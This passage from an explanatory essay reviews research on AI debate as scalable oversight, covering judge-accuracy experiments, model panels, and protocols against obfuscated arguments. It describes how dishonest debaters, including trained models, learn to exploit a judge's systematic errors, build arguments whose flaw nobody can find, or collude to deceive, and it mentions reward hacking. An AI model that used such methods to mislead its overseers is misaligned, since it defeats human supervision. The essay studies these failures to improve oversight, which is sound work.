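Michael, Mahdi and colleagues allowed longer exchanges and used skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and end the session when they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04), and the debates were shorter than the consultancies.

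Michael and colleagues used both a debate and a consultancy to test the question of why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans. The true answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, one side showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and planted it in a stolen car. The judge ended 99% confident of the truth. In the consultancy, the judge questioned the consultant for much longer, and even asked what somebody defending the other answer would say. The consultant mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans but not that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge ended 60% confident of the false answer.

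In 52% of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that went wrong, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, and in a quarter of them the judge had stopped after one round, before anybody could reply.

Debate had no such advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly for false answers, and judges in its consultancies were right more often when it defended the false answer (87%) than when it defended the true one (74%).

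In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results from models by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and use the one most likely to convince. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. A model judge that had not read the story but was otherwise as capable as the debaters was right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

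### Why better debaters helped the truth

Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive raised judges' accuracy, whereas making consultants more persuasive had lowered it, because it helped consultants with wrong answers more. They held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models using different ways of improving an argument. They gave each debater one rating for defending true answers and another for defending false ones, on the scale used for chess players. Debaters did better with true answers, and the gap was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same debater then argued with each other about new questions, judges were more accurate if the debater was more persuasive.

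The likely reason is that skill helps the true side more when an opponent can reply. When human judges chose wrongly, the most common cause was that the debater with the true answer had picked poor quotations, as in the debate about Paul. A more skilled debater finds the right ones. Skill can also help a liar find more misleading quotations, but his opponent can then put them in context. A consultant has no opponent, so a misleading quotation keeps its full effect.

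The tournament is weaker evidence than it seems that persuasive skill itself helps the truth. A debater's rating depended most on which model it used, and a better model probably also reads stories better. All these debates also relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the false answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

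### Two sides are better than one

If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that does not by itself show that truth has an advantage, because in half of these consultancies the judge hears only the wrong side. Elasky and colleagues add that a consultant may argue badly for an answer it would never have given, which also makes consultancy look worse than it should. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval.

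To find truth's advantage, we have to compare each procedure with judges who answer alone. Persuaders argue for each side equally often in both debates and these consultancies, so the corrected truth advantage is again twice the gain in accuracy. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always began close to 50% confidence, so in the table we assume they would have been right half the time alone.

| Experiment | Right when alone | Right after consultancy | Right after debate | Truth advantage, consultancy (points) | Truth advantage, debate (points) |
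|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 48 | 68 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 60 | 56 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 36 | 56 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 12 | 56 |

Truth had an advantage in every row, even in consultancies. Consultancy did much better here than in the conspiracy experiments, and verified quotations are a likely reason, because they stopped consultants from inventing evidence. Debate also did better than consultancy, and in the first row this made a judge's verdict much stronger evidence. Dishonest human consultants succeeded 40% of the time, so honest ones must have succeeded about 88% of the time. A consultant's success in persuading the judge therefore multiplied the odds that the consultant's answer was true by 88/40, or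 2.2. After a debate, the judge's verdict multiplied the odds that the chosen answer was true by 84/16, or about 5.

Debate has done less well when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Carro and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate in this setting was little better than having judges answer alone, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. In the maths experiment by Sudhir and colleagues, the agent score difference was also only slightly higher with debate than with no advice. So debate helped the judges who couldn't see the stories partly by giving them evidence.

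Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps a judge who already has the evidence. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the theory that an opponent helps by pointing to the weakest step, since this works only if the opponent can find that step and the judge then examines it.

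The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Rebuttal may matter more when the story is hidden from the judge, because a debater can't put a quotation in context until the other side has used it.

### People who already had a view

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test on 507 people with questions about the real world, on which participants, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story, could already have opinions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and the printing of human organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Participants first said whether they believed the development had happened, and the researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half began with the wrong view. Participants then chose between two more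 specific statements, read an exchange of three rounds, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. One debater mentioned that Concorde had entered service in 1976. The other denied that anybody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Participants had no verified quotations and had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to judge from the arguments and what they already knew about Concorde.

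The table includes people who read a debate before going on to discuss it with others. Their figures are from before the discussion.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
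| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028) but did not improve after consultancy. However, the debate group happened to start well below 50%. If some of them had been guessing and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debate had no effect.

Combining the three debate groups largely removes this problem, because their overall accuracy started at 48.5%. It rose to 58.6% after the debates, which corrected 58 people and misled 25, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The corrected truth advantage is therefore about 20 points, rather than the 33 that the main group alone would suggest. This is much smaller than the 56 or 68 points in debates about hidden stories.

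Carro and colleagues' data give stronger evidence that truth has an advantage in debate than that debate is better than consultancy. The combined debate groups improved by about 13 points more than the consultancy group, but with only 80 people in consultancies, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. People in consultancies became no more accurate, although their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

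Some of the benefit may have carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and answered a question about a different aspect of the same development. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the difference could be due to chance.

In the main debate group, people who began with the wrong general view improved from 20% to 44%, and people with the right one from 62% to 70%. Debate therefore seemed to help most where starting beliefs were worst, though neither change is statistically reliable by itself and the first group had more room to improve. In Rahman and colleagues' 2025 experiment on COVID-19 claims, however, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream beliefs than among sceptics. People have usually thought more about COVID-19 than about supersonic airliners, and a sceptic who knows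 the arguments may be harder to persuade. Irving and colleagues had worried from the start that a judge's false beliefs could undermine debate. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

### When models judge

To use debate on a large scale, AI developers will need models to do much of the judging, but models gained less from debate than people did. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before debates and 78.9% after. Consultancy lowered its accuracy by about as much. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models hardly changed. Accuracy fell for all three small open models, most of all for Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

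Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the facts were probably already in these models' training data, so a debate gave them little new information and another well-argued case for the false answer. By the measure used above, Claude Sonnet 4's drop is a truth advantage of about −13 points, although it could be due to chance (p = .068).

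To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers also told some models to hold the right or the wrong general view. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever view it had been given, but made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate, by 7 and 10 points respectively. These results are hard to interpret because the models were told both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept the wrong view may only have been following the first instruction.

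### Panels of judges

A panel could make up for its members' errors. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by putting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%.

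The gain from voting is almost exactly what we would expect if the judges made their mistakes independently. If three such judges are each right 58.6% of the time, at least two of them will be right 62.8% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have, so it can increase an existing advantage for truth but can't create one. This is also why the majority did worse than individuals before the debate.

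People who discussed the debate in small groups became more confident but no more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. In the experiments with logic puzzles, one member who understood the answer could demonstrate it to the rest, but nobody can demonstrate by reasoning alone how many megajoules a fusion reactor has produced.

A more worrying pattern appeared when panels of three or seven model judges read a debate and then exchanged arguments. The researchers counted how often judges in the minority gave up their answer.

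| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges with the wrong answer abandoned theirs, even though they were more confident. In mixed panels, judges with the wrong answer changed their minds more often, but the difference was statistically clear only with seven judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the advantage for falsehood in identical panels may challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer another explanation, which seems at least as likely, that models held on to the wrong view more firmly because they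 had been instructed to hold it. Members of the mixed panels used different models and also played people of different backgrounds, so it is unclear which of these caused the reversal.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were less accurate when they had to reach a consensus (44.0%) than when they could disagree (49.0%), mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion.

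### Debaters who learn the judge's weaknesses

Apart from the search programs that chose pixels, the debaters in these experiments were people or ordinary models told to persuade. The original proposal was to train models on debates, which gives them thousands of chances to learn what will fool a judge.

Early results of such training are encouraging on average. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate when debaters had trained against copies of themselves. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026. In the first, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, compared with ordinary training on another model's ratings. In the second, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems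 with a weaker model as judge. The debaters' answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Carro and colleagues also summarise, explain why exploitation could defeat debate even if judges are usually right. Random errors do little harm because a debater can't plan around them, but a debater can exploit systematic ones. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of the statements that might end a debate, but always wrong about the other 1%. A dishonest debater who learns which statements those are can steer every debate towards one of them. The judge would still be right about 99% of statements picked at random, but could be wrong about nearly all the statements that end debates.

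Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. If three judges independently err on 10% of statements each, a majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. If all three are copies of one model and make the same errors, the majority will be wrong on 10%, and adding more copies won't help. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were indeed no more accurate than panels of three.

More capable judges may be harder to exploit. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of varying general ability debate and judge questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. The results were similar on two of three other sets of questions. These results are less reassuring than they sound, because Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' ability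 to make little difference when each faces an opponent who resists. They also warn that debaters may cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

Nobody had trained these debaters against the judges they faced, either. The same is true of Carro and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for fixed statements without knowing what its readers believed. A debater that could choose its falsehoods and had practised on similar readers would probably mislead more than 25 people for every 58 it corrected.

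## Arguments that neither side can refute in time

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could expose Alice's false total only because he always knew which half of the range she had miscounted. But a debater can be certain that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe how they met this problem in debates between people. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and argued about tricky questions, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs with various things frozen inside them melt. The judges were online workers who knew much less. At first, dishonest debaters got away with familiar tricks. One used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument, and the ice plus an air bubble in another. Barnes and Christiano countered this with *cross-examination*, in which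 the opponent can question a copy of the debater who knows nothing of the later debate and so can't choose the more convenient meaning. (Nobody can copy a person, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part stood in.)

Other rule changes dealt with other tricks, but none dealt with *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find with the effort available.

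### One false step among a thousand

The simplest example in the report concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any smaller factors. The honest debater cites a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which is far too hard for a number this large. He can say that the dishonest debater's argument contains an error he can't locate, but she can say the same about his proof.

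Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could probably convince a judge that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of an enormous number. But in the physics debates, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because logicians count "A implies F" as false only when A is true and F is false. She then splits each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Each is equally likely to be the false one, and she doesn't know which it is either.

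Honest arguments can look much the same. An expert may know the answer from experience or intuition but need a very long argument to convince someone who has neither. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that each had about 30 steps with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

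Nobody has established how common the problem is. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had constructed several of these arguments and judged them by eye, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the method works. The logical recipe proves that obfuscated arguments are possible, but not that a debater can easily construct one for any falsehood.

### What ten checks are worth

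Suppose a judge hears an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right for its conclusion to follow. If the conclusion is false, exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which. The judge has time to check ten steps at random, so he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

If a listener can find the flaw in only 1% of flawed arguments, and rejects an argument only when he finds a flaw, he accepts every sound argument and 99% of the flawed ones. Truth then has an advantage of one percentage point. His being persuaded multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which raises a probability of 50% to 50.3%.

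If he instead rejected every long argument, he would accept no flawed ones, but no sound ones either, so truth would have no advantage. If he accepted half of the arguments that survive his checks, he would accept 50% of the sound ones and 49.5% of the flawed ones, and the ratio would still be 1.01. Only more checking can raise that ratio. To accept every sound argument and at most 5% of the flawed ones, he would have to check 950 steps.

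In an ordinary debate, the opponent does this searching for him. Here the opponent can only say that there is probably a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest opponent will say the same about a sound argument.

The judge is much better off if a conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong. If 250 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

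### Writing the whole argument out

The first proposed solution restricts debate to arguments that somebody can write out in full, in steps simple enough for a person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which Alice writes the argument, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has 1,000 steps, Bob can go through them all and will find a wrong one if it exists, so the judge's check of the step he names is as reliable as checking all 1,000.

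Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to these two properties. The trick with RSA-2048 fails under these rules because nobody can check "there is no prime factor below X" in one step. Alice would have to write out a division for every candidate, and there are far too many candidates for her to do that.

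Some steps require judgments that people disagree on. One example in the paper is a review of research on caffeine and learning that must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice estimates that 75% of people would see such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the proof requires a limit on their combined effect. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times ε, where K is fixed for the argument. The number of human judgments then grows with K² but not with the number of steps. Even when K is 1, though, the published protocol would collect millions of answers to settle one objection, so the result matters more as a proof of principle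 than as a practical procedure.

The main limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be impossibly long even when the AI system's own version is short. Debate was originally meant to avoid this by exploring only a small part of the argument, but obfuscation causes trouble for that approach.

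### Estimating where the flaw might be

The second solution lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten, but no longer expects Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced *prover-estimator debate*, in which Alice splits her claim into a few parts and Bob gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That part becomes the next claim, and they continue until they reach a question simple enough for a human judge. If Bob's probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points according to the size of the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. In every round before the last, the scoring compares Bob's probability for a claim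 with his later probabilities for its parts, and only the last round uses the judge's answer.

Suppose Alice's 1,000 steps fall into ten groups of 100, and one step is false. Bob gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. Alice can pick a group and claim that 90% is too low, but obfuscating the argument has hidden the flaw from her as well as from Bob. She will be right nine times in ten and gain a little, and the tenth time she will lose nine times as much. Her gains and losses cancel out on average, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

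But Bob can be dishonest too. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob claims that one is false and gives each step a 99.9% probability of being true. When the human judge confirms a step, Bob is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by being right. The protocol therefore rewards Alice properly only when her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. If the conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because one error in a random place gives each step a 0.1% chance of being wrong but always makes the conclusion wrong. If the conclusion depends only on whether a majority of studies support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is 4.

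An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the argument, the number of times Alice splits a claim before reaching a question for the judge.

- If Alice knows the answer to every part and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a question, whatever Bob does.
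- Whatever strategy Alice adopts, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average score over all questions to c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

If Alice lies on 30% of questions, she can therefore earn at most about 70% of what honesty guarantees her. The second half holds even for unstable arguments, so instability can make the protocol reject truths but doesn't make it reward lies.

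This guarantee holds on average over many questions, not on each one, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra part Alice splits a claim into, so the number of parts has to stay small. In the discussion below the summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving added that Bob must know what Alice knows. If Alice were a stronger model than Bob, she could use arguments that she can follow but he can't.

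Barnes praised the technical work there but did not think it solved the examples in the 2020 report, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving respond to part of this worry by showing that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it was independent.

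The one attempt to train models this way did not get far enough to test the idea. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. It often split a claim into parts that had little to do with the claim. Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, and they included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

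### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let Bob object directly that Alice's argument is unstable. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one part, which becomes the next claim. At the last step, a human judge answers a single question, and Alice loses if the judge's answer differs from hers.

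Suppose Alice claims that a majority of the papers on a subject support some assumption, because two-thirds of them do. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one of her supporting papers at random. But if she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the majority, and his chance could be as low as one in 50. He therefore objects that the argument is too delicate.

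*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this reasoning to any way of combining the parts. A set of parts is a *sensitive block* if Alice being wrong about exactly those parts would change the conclusion. Bob gives each part a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight he can use. It is 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, 50 when 50 of 99 do, and 1,000 when a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps. It equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols can handle the same arguments.

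Bob picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she is wrong about form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. If the rules allow no split to have a sensitivity above ρ, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is again the depth.

For example, an argument that splits each claim into 99 parts, three times over, ends in nearly a million simple questions. If ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching one that Alice has answered wrongly. If they repeat the debate about 190 times, he has a 95% chance of catching her at least once. An honest Alice with a suitable argument survives every repetition. A judge who sees her survive them all should multiply the odds that she is right by at least 20, compared with 1.01 for the judge who checked ten steps out of 1,000.

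Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each side does best by being honest whatever the other side does. If Alice's answer is true and she has a suitable argument, she wins however Bob plays. If her answer is false, Bob only needs to follow the sampling rule, and enough repetitions will almost certainly expose her, even if he doesn't know which parts are false and can't predict what she will do. The guarantee also covers each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate could fail on some questions and still work on average. But Alice loses by being honest if every argument she can find for a true answer is too delicate.

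Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and Bob and the judge want to reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below one half. Let m be the number of times they consult human judgment. Then

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

When ρ is 4, d is 3 and ε is 5%, they need at least 58 consultations. If the argument instead has 1,000 steps that must all hold, arranged in ten groups of ten groups of ten, ρ is 10 and they need at least 900 consultations. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, sees the whole structure of the argument and can question Alice as much as he likes.

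It is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks only one step, because m also counts the times Bob works out for himself what a person would say. In doubly-efficient debate he has to do this for every step, so the procedure saves the judge's time but doesn't reduce the total amount of checking.

The same condition appears without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and design protocols in which a single system convinces the judge. One group of these protocols works for conclusions that would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed, because the judge can then check a sample. For a conclusion that depends on every answer, the paper cites other researchers' proof that no general shortcut exists.

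### Flaws that experiments leave out

A truth advantage measured where people can find the flaws in an argument is poor evidence about cases where they can't. In the debates about science-fiction stories, the opponent had read the story and could often expose a misleading quotation with a single line. An advantage there shows that judges respond to an exposed flaw, but not what they would do if the opponent could only insist that a flaw existed.

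An average can hide the difference between arguments that opponents can refute in time and those they can't. Suppose opponents can find the flaw in nine out of ten arguments for false answers, and that on those questions judges accept 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones. On the remaining questions, judges accept 100% of true answers and 99% of false ones. Over all the questions, a judge's acceptance of an answer multiplies the odds that it is true by 2.9, which looks respectable. But if a debater learned to make all her arguments like those in the last group, the figure would fall to 1.01, and the experimenter could not have foreseen this from the earlier average.

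Experimenters could look for this problem on checkable questions, because someone can know the answer without knowing where an argument against it goes wrong. It is easy to show that RSA-2048 is not prime, but very hard to find the false step in an argument that it is. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving said that experiments since the original report had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes would like experiments to require very reliable answers instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. That would help, since a procedure can beat a baseline comfortably while failing on every obfuscated argument.

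### What the theorems assume about the judge

All of these proofs treat human judgment as an *oracle*, which answers any question but whose workings nobody can inspect. In the simplest versions each question has one fixed answer, and in others a person has a fixed probability of saying yes. The correct conclusion is defined as the one that follows from these answers. If people reliably get a certain kind of question wrong, a debater counts as honest in the theorems by accurately predicting their mistake, and the protocol will support whatever follows from it.

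The researchers acknowledge this. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise as an open question whether their results could extend to a judge who answers some questions wrongly. When a reader asked about people who find any gloomy claim improbable, Irving replied that a systematic bias could make the outcome unsafe even if somebody examined every branch of the argument. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

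Stability doesn't remove the need for a judge who can tell whether a method is sound. A conclusion that two-thirds of a hundred papers support will survive if the judge misreads five of them at random. But if all the papers use a method that the judge wrongly believes to be sound, the conclusion loses its support, and the judge won't discover the mistake by checking any of the papers.

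## Whether moral judgments respond to the strength of arguments

Experimenters have no answer key for moral questions, so they can't assign one persuader the true answer and another the false one. They can instead give people either a good or a bad argument for the same conclusion and see whether the good one changes their judgments more.

Suppose 20% of people who have read no argument think a man should leave a good part of his money to strangers in his will. Among people who have read a bad argument for doing so, 35% think he should, and among people who have read a good one, 40% do. The good argument raised support by 20 points, but a bad one would have raised it by 15. Those 15 points come from reading any argument at all, because readers spent a few minutes thinking about one side or guessed what the experimenter hoped to hear. Only the other five points show that readers evaluated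 the reasoning.

In the simple model of argument, d − a is how much more often listeners reject flawed arguments than sound ones. Researchers can estimate this difference without knowing whether a conclusion is true, by comparing how listeners respond to good and bad arguments for it.

### A strong and a weak defence of incest

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) tested whether moral judgments respond to the strength of arguments, using a case where people are very hard to persuade. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother travelling together in France, decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues had used this story in interviews. Most people condemned the pair and gave nine reasons each on average, as Mercier and Sperber recount in the chapter *Reasoning about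 Moral and Political Topics*. The interviewer rebutted every reason, but most people still condemned the pair. Many psychologists took this to show that moral judgments come straight from feelings such as disgust. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) question that reading in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*.

Paxton and colleagues gave 142 people from a Harvard study pool either a strong or a weak argument in defence of the siblings Julie and Mark. The strong argument was that disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent the birth of children with a poor chance of surviving, and that because Julie and Mark could not have conceived, disgust was not enough to justify condemning them. The weak argument was that making love is the ultimate expression of love, so the world would contain more love if more siblings did it. Some readers judged the pair's behaviour at once, and others had to wait two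 minutes.

The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among readers who had to wait. This interaction between argument strength and time was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Still, it suggested that two minutes of thought were enough for the strength of an argument to start affecting people's judgments, which was encouraging for anyone designing a reflection procedure.

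In *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues describe a preregistered replication with 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno, who answered on their phones after lectures. The table gives the students' average ratings of the behaviour, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

| Time to think | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
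|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

Neither the strength of the argument (p = .36) nor the delay (p = .35) had a detectable effect, and the two showed no sign of interacting (p = .97). With an interaction as large as the original experiment's, the delay would have increased the strong argument's lead by about 1.2 points. The lead hardly changed, and the margin of error was about 0.6 points.

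A second preregistered replication had 717 participants. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which covers both replications, reports that the strength of the argument did have an effect this time, but a very small one. As before, time to think made no difference to the effect of strength. So neither replication found the interaction between strength and time to think, though their samples were about two and a half and five times as large as the original.

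Herec and colleagues suggest that their students were less liberal than the Harvard participants and had firmer views about incest. The students' ratings were much lower overall, and 121 of the 347 chose the lowest possible rating. The original effect might therefore exist among people who are less sure of their opinion, but nobody has shown that it does.

Paxton and colleagues also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, those that favour the greatest total benefit, after working through puzzles that reward reflection. That result is also in doubt. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper, at least one of them on this experiment. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarises a newer study, in which thinking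 about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. But participants in these experiments supplied their own reasons, if they considered any, so the results can't show whether good reasons influence people more than bad ones.

### Opposing reasons and counterexamples

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other one, or both. People who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than people who read only supporting ones, but the effect was small and most people kept their first decision.

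This experiment varied which side the reasons supported, not how good they were. Keeping a view after hearing an argument against it can also be sensible. Mercier and Sperber point out that people may have a sound intuition they can't put into words, or may trust an expert who could answer an argument that they can't. A listener who seldom changes his mind, but does so only for good arguments, is what a reflection procedure needs. Low rates of change don't rule out that many listeners are like this.

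A counterexample can shift people's moral beliefs further. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) examines belief in the principle that in matters of life and death you should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people strongly agree with this principle, yet nearly everyone also thinks that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. In the first experiment, participants rated the principle just after judging either this transplant case or a story with no moral content.

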